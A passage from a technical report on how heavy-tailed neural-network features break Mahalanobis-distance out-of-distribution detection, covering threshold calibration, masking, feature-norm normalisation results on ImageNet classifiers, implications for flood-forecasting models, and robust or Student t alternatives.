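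Heavy tails change this distribution. The multivariate t extends Student's t to several dimensions, and Ding (2016), in *On the Conditional Distribution of the Multivariate t Distribution*, points out that it differs from a Gaussian only by one random scaling factor. To draw a feature vector z from it, draw a Gaussian vector y with mean zero and covariance Ψ, draw a separate chi-squared number V with ν degrees of freedom, and compute

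z = μ + √(ν/V) · y.

When V happens to be small, the whole vector stretches. The matrix Ψ is called the scale matrix. The stretching makes the covariance of z larger than Ψ by a factor of ν/(ν − 2), provided ν is above 2. If we measure the squared distance with this true covariance, the constants combine to give

d(z) = (ν − 2) · W/V,

where W is the chi-squared number with D degrees of freedom that the Gaussian part alone would have produced. Dividing each of the two chi-squared numbers by its own degrees of freedom turns the ratio into the F distribution, as in StatProofBook's *Relationship between multivariate t-distribution and F-distribution*, so d(z) is D(ν − 2)/ν times an F variable with D and ν degrees of freedom. Cerioli, Perrotta and Torti (2026), in *Calibration of robust covariance estimation under heavy tails*, give the same law in an equivalent form and use it to set cutoffs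 for heavy-tailed data.

With ten features and ν = 5, the distance is six times an F-distributed variable. The table gives the false-alarm rates that result if a developer sets the threshold from the chi-squared distribution instead.

| Intended false-alarm rate | Chi-squared threshold | Actual rate | Threshold that gives the intended rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.3 | 11.5% | 28.4 |
| 1% | 23.2 | 7.4% | 60.3 |
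| 0.1% | 29.6 | 4.6% | 161.5 |
| One in a million | 46.9 | 1.7% | about 2,660 |

A forecasting centre that runs 1,000 familiar inputs through this detector would expect 10 false alarms under the Gaussian assumption, but gets about 74. Raising the threshold from 23.2 to 29.6 should cut the false alarms by a factor of ten, but cuts them by only a little over a third. They come from the most extreme familiar inputs, such as the strongest storms in the record.

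The average squared distance would not reveal the problem. With the true covariance, it is exactly D for any distribution with a finite variance, because each direction contributes 1 on average. In the example, the t data and Gaussian data both average 10, but the t data have more small distances and a few very large ones. The median squared distance is 6.4 for the t data and 9.3 for a Gaussian.

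More features make the false alarms more frequent. For a Gaussian with 512 features, the squared distance is a sum of 512 independent terms whose fluctuations largely cancel, so it stays near 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The 1% threshold is 589, only 15% above the average. Under a multivariate t with ν = 5, a single factor stretches all 512 terms together, so their fluctuations no longer cancel. About 24% of familiar inputs then exceed the 1% threshold, and about 22% exceed the 0.1% threshold. As the number of features grows, the false-alarm rate approaches 30%, whatever rate the threshold was set for. *Quadratic Forms of Multivariate t-Distributions* (2026) covers the dependence behind this result, showing that squared sums that would be independent under a Gaussian remain dependent under a t. The 24% is close to a worst case for ν = 5 because it assumes that every feature shares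 the same stretching factor. If each feature had its own heavy tail, much of the variation would average out.

Software that fits a multivariate t distribution often returns the scale matrix Ψ, which a developer can also mistake for the covariance. Ψ is smaller than the covariance, so distances measured with it are larger. With ten features and ν = 5, using Ψ with a chi-squared threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate produces a rate of 18%.

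A similar problem may affect a model for forecasting spacecraft orbits. *Continuous-Time Probabilistic Correctors for Uncertainty-Aware Physics-Based Spacecraft Trajectory Forecasting* (Shahid, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) models the error of each forecast position as a three-dimensional t distribution, but uses a chi-squared cutoff to define the region that should contain the error. If the matrix is a scale matrix, as the paper's formula for the expected distance treats it, and the errors follow a t distribution with ν = 5, a region labelled 95% would contain about 84% of them. The paper's calibration measure compares the average squared distance with its expected value, so it can look right even when the edge of the region is in the wrong place.

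Choosing the threshold from a calibration set avoids the chi-squared assumption, but the set has to be large enough. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a 1% threshold depends on roughly the ten largest distances, and a 0.1% threshold on the largest one or two. When the tail is heavy, these distances vary a great deal from one calibration set to another.

### Masking

The calculations so far used the true covariance. In practice, a developer has to estimate it from training data, and extremes in those data enlarge the estimate. Anomalies well outside the ordinary data can then look unremarkable, an effect statisticians call masking.

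If 990 of a feature's 1,000 training values are ordinary, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 10 are extremes at 20, the fitted mean is 0.2. The variance is 0.99 × 1 for the ordinary points plus 0.01 × 0.99 × 20² for the gap between the two groups, or 4.95 in total, so the fitted standard deviation is about 2.2. A new input at 5 is five standard deviations from the mean of the ordinary data, and fewer than one in a million Gaussian points would be that far out. But it is only about 2.2 fitted standard deviations from the fitted mean. Its squared distance of 4.7 is below the 1% chi-squared threshold of 6.6, so the detector accepts it as in-distribution.

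The extremes still stand out in this example, at almost nine fitted standard deviations, but a larger group of them could be hidden too. If a fraction ε of the training data sits together at a distant point, moving that point further out also increases the fitted spread, so the group's distance from the mean only approaches √((1 − ε)/ε) fitted standard deviations. This limit is about 10 for ε = 1% and only 2 for ε = 20%.

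Hubert and colleagues show masking in chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. They computed ordinary Mahalanobis distances from 13 constituents and compared them with distances from an estimate that leaves out the most scattered wines. Seven wines stood out clearly in the second set, but the ordinary distances flagged none of them. When only two constituents, malic acid and proline, were used, the outliers also changed the apparent correlation between them, which was −0.37 by the ordinary estimate but close to zero (0.10) for the bulk of the wines.

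This change of shape affects the choice of repair. In the one-feature example, setting the threshold from a calibration set would largely solve the problem. A threshold that passes 95% of familiar inputs would be about two units from the mean and would flag the input at 5. With several features, the extremes can inflate the fitted variance in one direction and leave the others unchanged. If we add a second, independent feature with a standard deviation of 1 and no extremes, the point (5,0) has a squared distance of 25 and the point (0,3) has one of 9, measured against the ordinary data. With the fitted covariance, the first drops to 4.7 and the second stays at 9. The detector then ranks the two points in the wrong order, and any threshold that flags (5,0) also flags (0,3).

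A few extreme values can inflate the estimated variance in any direction, including the low-variance directions where Kamoi and Kobayashi found most of the signal for detecting images of house numbers. If a direction's estimated variance grows fivefold, its contribution to the squared distance falls to a fifth.

### Unstable estimates

Even when a fitted covariance is right on average, heavy tails make it vary more from one training set to the next. For one feature with n independent training values, the relative error of the estimated variance is about √((κ − 1)/n), where κ is the kurtosis. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. With 1,000 values, the typical error is 4.5% for a Gaussian, which has κ = 3, and 8.9% for a t-distribution with ν = 5 degrees of freedom, which has κ = 9. Reducing the t-distribution's error to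 4.5% would take 4,000 values.

At ν = 4 and below, the average fourth power is infinite, and the formula no longer applies. For ν = 3, the estimated variance still converges, but its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size instead of the square root, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a Gaussian. A single value can dominate the estimate. In 1,000 values drawn from this t-distribution, the chance that at least one lies 60 or more standard deviations from the mean is about one in 500. If the true variance is 1, a value 60 standard deviations from the mean adds 60²/1,000 = 3.6 to the estimate.

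For ν ≤ 2 the variance is infinite. *Generalized likelihood ratio test detector for a modified replacement model target* (2020) mentions this limit in a detector for hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each pixel. The detector models the image background as a multivariate t. When the variance is infinite, the sample covariance has no finite value to converge to. It tends to grow as more data arrive, so the distance of any fixed input tends to shrink. Collecting more training data would then make a detector that uses this distance less sensitive.

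These errors also matter in signal processing, where engineers estimate background noise from training samples and test new signals against it. *On the distributions of some statistics related to adaptive filters* (2021) shows how the standard detection statistics change when the training samples follow a t-distribution instead of a Gaussian. Users can therefore calculate the effect of the mismatch before relying on a detector.

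Estimating the covariance is still a problem even when the right family of distributions is known. In simulations with only 50 points in five dimensions and ν = 3, Cerioli and colleagues had to raise their t-based cutoff by about 50% to allow for the estimated covariance, even though they used a method designed to resist outliers.

### What survives

Heavy tails alone need not spoil the ranking of inputs. Many heavy-tailed distributions, including the multivariate t, are elliptical, which means that their density is the same everywhere on an ellipse (or its counterpart in more dimensions) around the centre. Hubert and colleagues write the density of an elliptical distribution with a single peak as

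f(z) = g(d(z)) / √|Σ|,

where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ, a constant, and g is a strictly decreasing function. A larger distance then always means a lower density. For a Gaussian, g falls exponentially with the squared distance. For a multivariate t measured with its covariance, it falls as the power (ν − 2 + d)^(−(D+ν)/2). The two functions assign very different densities to a point at d = 100, but they agree that it is less probable than a point at d = 50.

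A developer who replaces a Gaussian density with a t density, keeping the same centre and covariance, gets the same ranking of inputs and therefore the same AUROC and FPR95. Multiplying the covariance by a constant doesn't change the ranking either, so confusing the scale matrix with the covariance affects only a threshold taken from theory. If the estimated covariance has the right shape, only the threshold has to be improved.

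The better threshold misses OOD inputs that the Gaussian one would flag. With ten features and ν = 5, holding false alarms to 1% requires a threshold of 60.3 instead of 23.2, so any OOD input with a distance between the two now passes. No choice of model can avoid this, because extreme but familiar inputs also occur at those distances, and the distance alone can't separate them from unfamiliar ones.

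### When the ranking fails

The argument needs one centre, and one function g that applies in every direction. Forecasting data can break both conditions.

When features have different tails, the distance can rate the more likely of two inputs as the more unusual. Take two independent features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the first Gaussian and the second a t with ν = 3. The squared distance is 25 at (5,0) and 36 at (0,6), so the detector rates the second point as more unusual. But the first feature falls outside ±5 about once in 1.7 million inputs, while the second falls outside ±6 about once in 530, and the density at (0,6) is almost 200 times the density at (5,0). In a flood model, the first feature might follow air temperature and the second rainfall. The detector could then accept a temperature that should almost never occur while flagging a fairly ordinary downpour.

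Different classes may also have different tails. A model might have two weather regimes whose features have the same covariance, so that sharing one matrix loses nothing. Suppose one feature is Gaussian in the first regime and follows a t distribution with ν = 3 in the second. A threshold of four standard deviations on that feature flags about one familiar input in 16,000 from the first regime and one in 160 from the second. Any single threshold is too strict for one regime or too loose for the other, and the overall false-alarm rate does not show which regime the alarms come from.

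Extremes may also lie on only one side of the mean. A distance treats deviations above and below the mean alike, but rainfall can't be negative. Suppose daily rainfall, measured in multiples of its mean, follows an exponential distribution, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 4 is three standard deviations above the mean, so its squared distance is 9, and rainfall exceeds it about once in 55 days. A reading of −1 is possible only if the gauge is faulty, but it is two standard deviations below the mean, so its squared distance is just 4. The detector therefore ranks the impossible reading as less anomalous than the wet day. The exponential is only on the border of the heavy-tailed distributions, and a heavier upper tail would raise the standard deviation, putting the impossible reading even fewer standard deviations from the mean.

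The last problem is that heavy-tailed variables can become extreme together even when they are uncorrelated. In a Gaussian, two uncorrelated variables are independent, so if each exceeds its threshold on one day in a thousand, both do so on one day in a million. In a multivariate t with ν = 3, two uncorrelated variables both exceed their one-in-a-thousand thresholds about once in 8,500 days, because the same factor scales both. From Ding's formula for the conditional distribution of a multivariate t, if one of these variables lies k standard deviations from its mean, the variance of the other becomes (1 + k²)/2 times its usual value. At k = 5, the other variable's standard deviation is 3.6 times as large as usual, whereas in a Gaussian it would not change.

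Joint extremes of this kind don't change the ranking, because the multivariate t is elliptical. The stretching factor makes a pair of high values exactly as common as one high and one low. River levels lack this symmetry, because storms raise them across a region and rarely raise one river while lowering its neighbour.

For example, two gauges on neighbouring rivers might have levels that are independent on ordinary days, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On 1% of days, a storm raises both by 5. The covariance matrix reflects these storms only as an increase in each gauge's variance to about 1.25 and a correlation of about 0.2. The correlation is weak because it averages over all days, and the gauges are independent on 99% of them. A typical storm day at (5,5) then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 33, while a day at (4,−3), with one river very high and the other very low, has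 a squared distance of about 25. The detector therefore scores the storm day as more anomalous, although the density at (5,5) is about 2,700 times as high as at (4,−3).

### Heavy-tailed data and heavy-tailed features

The distance score uses features, so the tails of the features matter, and these can differ from the tails of the data. A flood model's features may not have heavy tails even if rainfall and river flow do, and the reverse is also possible.

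*An adaptive ensemble filter for heavy-tailed distributions* explains that if an input vector follows a multivariate t, multiplying it by a matrix and adding a constant gives another multivariate t with the same ν, and so equally heavy tails. The distance doesn't change under any invertible linear map, so rescaling the features has no effect on it. Standardising every input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 therefore does nothing about heavy tails.

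Non-linear operations can make a tail heavier or lighter. Squaring a variable that follows a t-distribution with ν = 3 produces one with infinite variance. Exponentiating a Gaussian variable produces a heavy-tailed one, so a network can create heavy tails from data that had none. Taking a logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one. The hyperbolic tangent, common in networks that process time series, maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, so its output cannot have a heavy tail.

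Compression makes the tails of the features look more Gaussian, but it can also prevent the detector from distinguishing between extreme values. The hyperbolic tangent of 5 is 0.9999, and that of 60 is 1 to many decimal places. If rainfall reached the features only through this function, a storm at 5 standard deviations and an unprecedented one at 60 would get almost the same score. This would remove the false alarms, but also any warning that the second storm was different.

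A ReLU keeps the upper tail of its input and removes the lower one, so a symmetric heavy tail becomes one-sided. The upper tail can survive many layers. In the far regions that Hein and colleagues' proof relies on, a ReLU network is linear, so its features grow in proportion to the input unless the function is constant in that direction. A power-law tail in the input can therefore reach the last features with the same exponent. But the network might have learned to give that direction very little weight, and then the tail would show only at values far beyond those in the training data.

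## Do the features of trained networks have heavy tails, and does normalising them help?

A network can lengthen or shorten the tails of its data, so we have to measure its features to know what tails they have. Müller and Hein did this for image classifiers because the Mahalanobis distance worked well on some accurate networks and badly on others. On NINCO, a set of photographs from outside the ImageNet classes, the distance had an FPR95 of 31.3% with one Vision Transformer, which classified 84.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, and 58.2% with SwinV2-B, which was 87.1% accurate.

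### Three checks of the Gaussian assumption

The first check uses the feature norm ‖z‖, the length of the feature vector. If z is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, its squared norm has mean ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ), where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances. The variance of the squared norm is 2 tr(Σ²) + 4μᵀΣμ, which is usually small compared with the square of that mean when there are many features. If the 1,024 features of SwinV2-B were independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, the norm would average about 32 with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

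Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B's features and compared their norms with those of the real training images' features. The real norms varied far more, both between and within classes, and their distribution had long tails. The well-behaved Vision Transformer had feature norms about as uniform as the Gaussian model predicts.

Next, they subtracted each image's class mean from its features and plotted the quantiles of the result against those of a Gaussian along three directions in feature space. Gaussian data would give a straight line. The plots for SwinV2-B and for DeiT3, another image classifier, bent away from the line at the ends because large deviations were much more common than under a Gaussian. The plot for the well-behaved Vision Transformer was close to straight.

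The last check concerns the covariance that all classes share. For a class with its own covariance Σ_i, let

A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ_i − Σ) Σ^(−1/2).

Once the features are rescaled so that the shared variance is 1 in every direction, a class's variance along a unit vector u differs from 1 by uᵀAu. Müller and Hein averaged the square of this difference over all directions and classes. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared variance by about half (√0.26 ≈ 0.51). It was 0.24 for DeiT3 and 0.05 for the well-behaved Vision Transformer.

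Differences in variance between classes could produce some of the long tails. The quantile plots pool all 1,000 classes, and a pool of Gaussians with different variances has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. If every class in SwinV2-B were Gaussian, a deviation of 0.26 would give the pooled features an average kurtosis of about 3 × 1.26 = 3.8, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. But the norms also varied too much for a Gaussian within single classes, so unequal variances probably don't fully explain the long tails.

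The plots show that the features of several widely used networks have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Müller and Hein call the features heavy-tailed in this loose sense, which includes tails that decay as fast as an exponential. The plots don't show how quickly the tails fall, so readers can't work out from them how often a value twenty standard deviations from the mean would occur.

### Short feature vectors pass as familiar

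In SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis distance rose with the norm of the feature vector, whether or not the image was in-distribution. Many of the OOD images had fairly short feature vectors, so they got low scores and the detector accepted them.

Müller and Hein tested this by multiplying the features of the OOD images by a constant and leaving those of the familiar images unchanged. The detector flagged every OOD image when they doubled the features and accepted essentially all of them when they halved the features. It still accepted them when the constant was zero, which made every OOD image's features the same vector of zeros. That vector resembles no class, but its distance to a class mean, measured with the fitted covariance, was smaller than that of the most distant 5% of familiar images.

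This explains why the Mahalanobis distance sometimes misses images that look nothing like a photograph, such as a plain black square. Such images contain little variation, so they tend to produce small activations and a short feature vector. Natural OOD photographs often had longer feature vectors than the familiar images, which contradicts earlier reports that OOD inputs have shorter ones. Müller and Hein attribute those reports mostly to simple networks and very long training.

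A constructed example with two features shows how variation in length can distort the distance. Suppose the feature vectors of class A point roughly along the horizontal axis and those of class B along the vertical axis. Their angles vary around the axis with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), and their lengths follow a gamma distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. Class A then has a variance of about 25 horizontally and 1.2 vertically, and class B has the reverse. The shared covariance is the average of the two class covariances, so its variance is about 13 in both directions, which fits neither class.

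An input halfway between the axes, at 45 degrees, belongs to neither class. If its length is 4, its squared distance to the nearest class mean is about 4.5, so a threshold of 6 accepts it. A class A input exactly on its axis with length 25 has a squared distance of about 17, so the same threshold flags it. The detector gets both inputs wrong because it mostly measures how far their lengths are from 10.

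### Dividing each vector by its length

The repair, which Müller and Hein call Mahalanobis++, is to replace every feature vector by

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

before estimating the class means and the shared covariance, and to do the same to each new input before scoring it. All the vectors then have length 1, and only their directions differ. The network itself does not change, so the repair needs no retraining and has no effect on the network's predictions.

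In the two-class example, the shared variance falls to about 0.005 in each direction. The unfamiliar input at 45 degrees now correctly gets a high score, about 117, and the long class A input correctly scores almost 0. Neither score depends on the input's length.

Normalising shortens the tails because it removes any factor that multiplies the whole feature vector. If z = r·v, where r is a random positive number with a heavy tail and v has light tails, then z and v are identical after normalising. The multivariate t also has such a factor, but it multiplies only the deviation from the mean, so normalising removes it completely only if the mean is zero. If the class means lie far from the origin, a heavy tail in the deviations perpendicular to the mean largely remains, although vectors of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart.

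How much normalising helps therefore depends on whether the excess variation is in the lengths of the feature vectors or in their directions. In SwinV2-B and DeiT3, much of it was in the lengths. Normalising brought their quantile plots closer to a straight line and reduced the deviation between class variances from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3.

After normalising, the detector's false alarms were also spread over more classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the wrongly flagged images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalising and 728 afterwards. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so flagging 5% of all test images at random would hit about 920 classes. Even after normalising, then, some classes had more than their share of false alarms.

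### Results on 44 networks

Müller and Hein presented the method at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They tested it on 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers with different architectures, sizes and training methods. They used five OOD sets from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark in which NINCO and SSB-hard are near and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImages-O are far. The table gives the mean FPR95 over the 44 networks.

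| OOD sets | Plain distance | Normalised | Relative distance | Relative, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 42.5% | 34.9% | 41.8% | 38.9% |
| Near OOD | 62.5% | 52.9% | 58.8% | 53.3% |
| Far OOD | 29.1% | 23.0% | 30.5% | 29.3% |
| NINCO alone | 53.8% | 42.9% | 49.2% | 43.2% |

Normalising reduced the plain distance's FPR95 for 41 of the 44 networks. The NINCO row is probably the most reliable, because most of the other sets contain some images that belong to ImageNet classes. For SwinV2-B, the FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, which is the same rate the well-behaved Vision Transformer had without normalising. But a detector with the average near-OOD result still accepts more than half of the unfamiliar images.

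The improvement varied widely. For one ResNet, trained to place images of the same class close together, FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, which alone accounts for more than one point of the 7.6-point average improvement. The method also helped on smaller images, lowering the mean FPR95 from 52.5% to 44.1% across eight networks trained on CIFAR-100.

The covariance still matters after normalising. Cosine similarity uses only the angle between an input and a class mean, and ignores how much the features vary in each direction. It had a worse FPR95 on NINCO than the normalised distance for 42 of the 44 networks.

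Normalising also fixed the failures on artificial images. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with noise and other synthetic images, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. The plain distance failed 5 tests with a ConvNeXtV2 network, 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with a Vision Transformer based on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The normalised distance failed no tests with any of the three networks.

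### The networks that did not improve

Müller and Hein list the three exceptions under their technical names.

| Network | Plain distance | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16-In21k-augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L16-In21k-augreg | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| ResNet50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |

The first is the well-behaved Vision Transformer from the earlier checks, and ViT-L16 is a larger version of it. Both were trained with augreg, a tuned combination of image alterations and penalties on the network's weights. Their feature norms varied little and had no correlation with the distance, and their tails were already close to Gaussian. In the smaller network, the deviation between class variances was 0.05 both before and after normalising. Normalising therefore had little to correct, but this doesn't explain why the results got worse. The small differences in norm that it removed may have carried some information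 about which images were unfamiliar.

It isn't clear why augreg gives such regular features, and changes to the final training can remove the effect. Another version of the smaller network started from the same pre-trained weights, but its final training used a different learning rate and different image alterations. It was slightly more accurate, at 85.1%, but the plain distance had an FPR95 of 54.2%, more than twice as high as for the first version. Normalising reduced this to 38.2%. A developer therefore can't tell from a network's architecture or accuracy whether its features need normalising.

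For ResNet50, by contrast, normalising the features lowered the average FPR95 on near OOD from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised it on far OOD from 32.2% to 43.0%. ResNet101 improved on average but had the same split, with near OOD falling from 73.1% to 58.7% and far OOD rising from 27.7% to 33.4%. The length of the feature vector probably helped to identify far-OOD images in these two networks. Normalising the relative distance made it worse on average for both networks and for the larger ResNet152.

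### Shrinking the norm by degrees

Janiak and colleagues took up the question of how much length to remove in the revised version of their study, a poster at ICML in 2026. Instead of either keeping the norm or discarding it, they transform the features with

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β.

This leaves the direction unchanged and turns a norm r into r^(1−β). Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives Müller and Hein's method. With β = 0.5, norms of 10 and 1,000 become about 3.2 and 32. Negative values of β exaggerate the differences in length, while values above 1 reverse the order of the lengths. For β below 1, if the tail of the original norm falls as the power −a, the tail of the new norm falls as the power −a/(1−β), so β = 0.5 changes a power of −3 to −6.

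The best β varied widely between networks, and between OOD sets for the same network, so a value tuned on one OOD set may not suit another. Janiak and colleagues therefore looked for properties of the in-distribution features that predict how well the distance will work, and chose two.

The first is the local intrinsic dimension, m, which estimates how many directions the data occupy in the neighbourhood of a typical point. If data locally fill an m-dimensional space, doubling the radius around a point captures about 2^m times as many neighbours. With r_j as the distance from a point to its jth nearest neighbour, the estimate for that point is

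m = −1 / [(1/k) Σ log(r_j / r_k)],

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours. Janiak and colleagues use k = 50 and average the result over the dataset.

The second is the spectral slope, s, which they find by sorting the eigenvalues of the shared covariance from largest to smallest, plotting their logarithms against rank and fitting a straight line. A steep line means that most of the variation within classes lies along a few directions. Across the networks they studied, those with a low product m·|s| tended to have a low FPR95. So a network whose features vary locally in many directions could still do well if the slope was gentle.

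To choose β for a network, they compute P(β) = m·|s| on held-out training data for a grid of β values between −2 and 2. They average P at the two ends of the grid, then select the β between them where P differs most from that average. If the curve has no clear peak or trough, they choose the β with the largest P.

The rule is hard to reconcile with the comparison across networks, where low values of P went with good detection. The curve for a single network usually has a peak, so the rule usually selects a high value. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a relationship between networks need not hold within one network as β changes. They offer a partial explanation based on how much the logarithm of the score varies among familiar inputs. The squared distance is the squared length of the deviation from the class mean, multiplied by a factor that is larger when the deviation points along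 low-variance directions. Changing β affects both the length and the factor, and the two effects often partly offset each other. Raising β made the scores of familiar inputs more variable in one Vision Transformer and less variable in the CLIP and BEiTv2 networks they show.

They then predicted this variability for each value of β from m, |s| and how far the sorted eigenvalues depart from a straight line. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual variability was 0.54, but it differed widely between networks. This is only moderate support, especially since they fitted the weights separately for each network.

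### A second test of normalising

In the same study, Janiak and colleagues also independently tested Müller and Hein's method. They used the same five OOD sets, with 21 vision networks, several of which Müller and Hein had also tested. The figures are mean FPR95.

| Score | No normalising (β = 0) | Full normalising (β = 1) | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| Relative distance | 38.3% | 37.5% | 37.3% |

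Full normalising helped the plain distance on 17 of the 21 networks. The average improvement was 2.8 points, much smaller than the 7.6 points Müller and Hein found. Differences in the networks tested explain some of the gap, but results also differ for what appears to be the same network. For a Vision Transformer based on CLIP, Müller and Hein report a fall from 43.2% to 28.1%, while Janiak and colleagues report a fall from 33.5% to 27.8%. The two groups also report slightly different accuracies for it (86.2% and 85.4%), so they may have prepared the images differently. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size depends on details of the set-up.

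The four networks that got worse include the two augreg networks that Müller and Hein had listed. FPR95 rose from 35.7% to 38.7% for the smaller network and from 25.3% to 28.2% for the larger. Choosing β from in-distribution data largely avoided these increases, giving 35.8% and 25.3%.

On average, though, the chosen β was only 0.4 points better than full normalising. It did better on 13 networks, worse on 6 and the same on 2. In the worst case, the large network EVA02-L, the chosen β gave an FPR95 of 40.2%, compared with 37.0% for the untouched features and 37.8% for full normalising. Someone who can't test on OOD data would lose little on average by always normalising fully (β = 1). The selection rule seems most useful for protecting networks like the augreg pair, whose features were already well behaved.

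Janiak and colleagues list three limits of their work. All the in-distribution data came from ImageNet, each network gets a single β for all its inputs, and the rule doesn't find the best β for every OOD set.

### What normalising could discard in a forecast

All the main evidence for normalising comes from image classifiers. None of the experiments used a model that predicts a quantity such as rainfall or river flow, and there is reason to expect such models to behave differently.

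A classifier's final layer compares features largely by their angle, so doubling the feature vector makes the classifier more confident but rarely changes its answer. A forecasting network often ends with a weighted sum of the features,

forecast = w·z + b,

where w holds the weights and b is a constant. Here, doubling z doubles the first term and changes the forecast. A network can therefore use the length of the feature vector to represent how much water is coming. It could also represent the amount by turning the vector towards or away from w, so whether the norm encodes the strength of an event is a question about each trained model. If it does, normalising discards that information.

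The two-class example shows what would be lost. Suppose direction now represents the type of flood (snowmelt along one axis, heavy rain along the other) and length represents the amount of water. The table gives the distance scores of three inputs for three values of β.

| Input | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large snowmelt flood, length 25 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar mixture at 45 degrees, length 4 | 4.5 | 13 | 117 |
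| Unprecedented snowmelt flood, length 200 | 2,780 | 350 | 0 |

Full normalising removes the false alarm on the large flood and flags the unfamiliar mixture, but it gives the unprecedented flood the same score as an ordinary snowmelt day. This would be harmless if the forecast stayed accurate at that size, but if the model underestimates floods larger than any in its training data, the detector would not warn the forecaster.

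Real networks add constants in every layer, so a stronger storm would rarely scale the features in exact proportion. Far from the training data, however, the scaling in ReLU networks is nearly proportional. As an input grows along a straight line, its features take the form a + tk, where a and k are fixed and t increases. Unless k is zero, the plain distance grows roughly as t², while the normalised vector approaches k/‖k‖ and its score levels off. If that direction resembles the training data, the detector will accept the input however large it gets.

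Whether normalising helps detect a broken sensor depends on how the fault changes the features. If one rain gauge reads ten times the true amount while its neighbours read normally, the direction of the feature vector would probably change, and normalising could make the fault easier to detect. A unit error that multiplied every rainfall input by the same number might mainly change the vector's length, and normalising would then hide the error.

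Partial normalising might be a reasonable compromise. In the example, β = 0.5 still gives the unprecedented flood by far the highest score. It also ranks the unfamiliar mixture above the large familiar flood, whereas the unnormalised distance ranks them the other way round. But the selection rule of Janiak and colleagues has been tested only on images, and it relies on geometry and does not account for which inputs a forecaster would want to see.

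Another option is to score direction with the normalised distance and monitor the norm separately. *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) describes the feature norm as a common OOD signal and derives a mathematical link between it and the uncertainty of a network's outputs. The norm would need both an upper and a lower limit, since Müller and Hein found that natural OOD photographs often had long feature vectors and noise images short ones. If the norm has a heavy tail, its upper limit will be as hard to set as the threshold on the original distance.

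Before choosing, a forecasting centre can sample from its model's fitted Gaussian and compare the norms of the samples with the real ones, as Müller and Hein did, to see whether the real norms vary too much. It can then plot the real norms against observed rainfall or river flow to see whether that variation follows the strength of the event. The plot can only cover strengths that have already occurred, so even if it shows a weak relationship, the norm could still be informative during a larger flood.

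## What can replace the Gaussian model and its threshold?

Normalising feature vectors shortens the tails only when the excess variation is in their lengths, so a forecasting model may still have heavy-tailed features afterwards. Developers can then change the score, which changes how the detector ranks inputs, or change only the threshold, which changes how many inputs it flags but not their ranking.

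### Fitting the covariance to the most compact data

To keep past extremes from masking anomalies, the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimates the covariance from a subset of the training data that probably contains no extremes. Out of n training vectors, it selects the subset E of size h for which

det S(E) is smallest,

where S(E) is the covariance matrix of the subset. The determinant is the product of the variances along the eigenvectors, so the method picks the most compact group of points. The mean of E becomes the new centre. The new covariance is S(E) multiplied by a constant that makes it correct for Gaussian data.

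*Robust Causal Analysis of Linear Cyclic Systems With Hidden Confounders* (2024) explains that a smaller h protects against more outliers but makes the estimate less precise. With h at about half of n, the estimate remains reliable even if nearly half the data are bad. But h must exceed the number of features, according to *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018), because otherwise the covariance matrix of every subset has a determinant of zero. A network with 512 features therefore needs more than 512 vectors in the subset, and far more for a stable estimate. Software also can't try every subset, because even the 59 wines in the masking example have about 59 quadrillion subsets of size 30.

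The new distances still need a threshold. Hubert and colleagues warn that the chi-squared cut-off often flags too many points when the distances come from an MCD fit. They say an F distribution gives a better cut-off for small samples.

More fundamentally, the method can't tell a recording error from a real storm. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ordinary days and equals 5 on stormy days, which make up a tenth of the record. A broken sensor reads −4. The classical fit has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 3.15, so the storm and the broken sensor both have a squared distance of 6.4, just below the 1% chi-squared threshold of 6.6, and the detector accepts both. A robust fit that recovered the ordinary days exactly would put the storm at a squared distance of 25 and the broken sensor at 16. The detector would then flag both, and any threshold that caught the sensor would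 also flag every storm.

So past extremes hide an anomaly under the classical fit, while the robust fit treats legitimate extremes as anomalies. Robust estimation is the right choice if the outliers in the record are mistakes, but if they are real storms, the detector needs a model that includes them. Giving stormy days their own class mean would work in this example, with a score of 0 for the storm and 16 for the sensor, but only because the storms form a tight group.

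### Student t models

Fitting a multivariate t is a compromise between keeping the extremes and discarding them. When developers fit it by maximum likelihood, each training vector contributes to the mean and the scale matrix with a weight of

w = (ν + D)/(ν + δ),

where D is the number of features and δ is the vector's squared distance measured with the scale matrix. With ten features and ν = 5, a vector at δ = 10 has a weight of 1, and one at δ = 160 has a weight of 0.09. Extremes still count, but they can no longer dominate the estimate.

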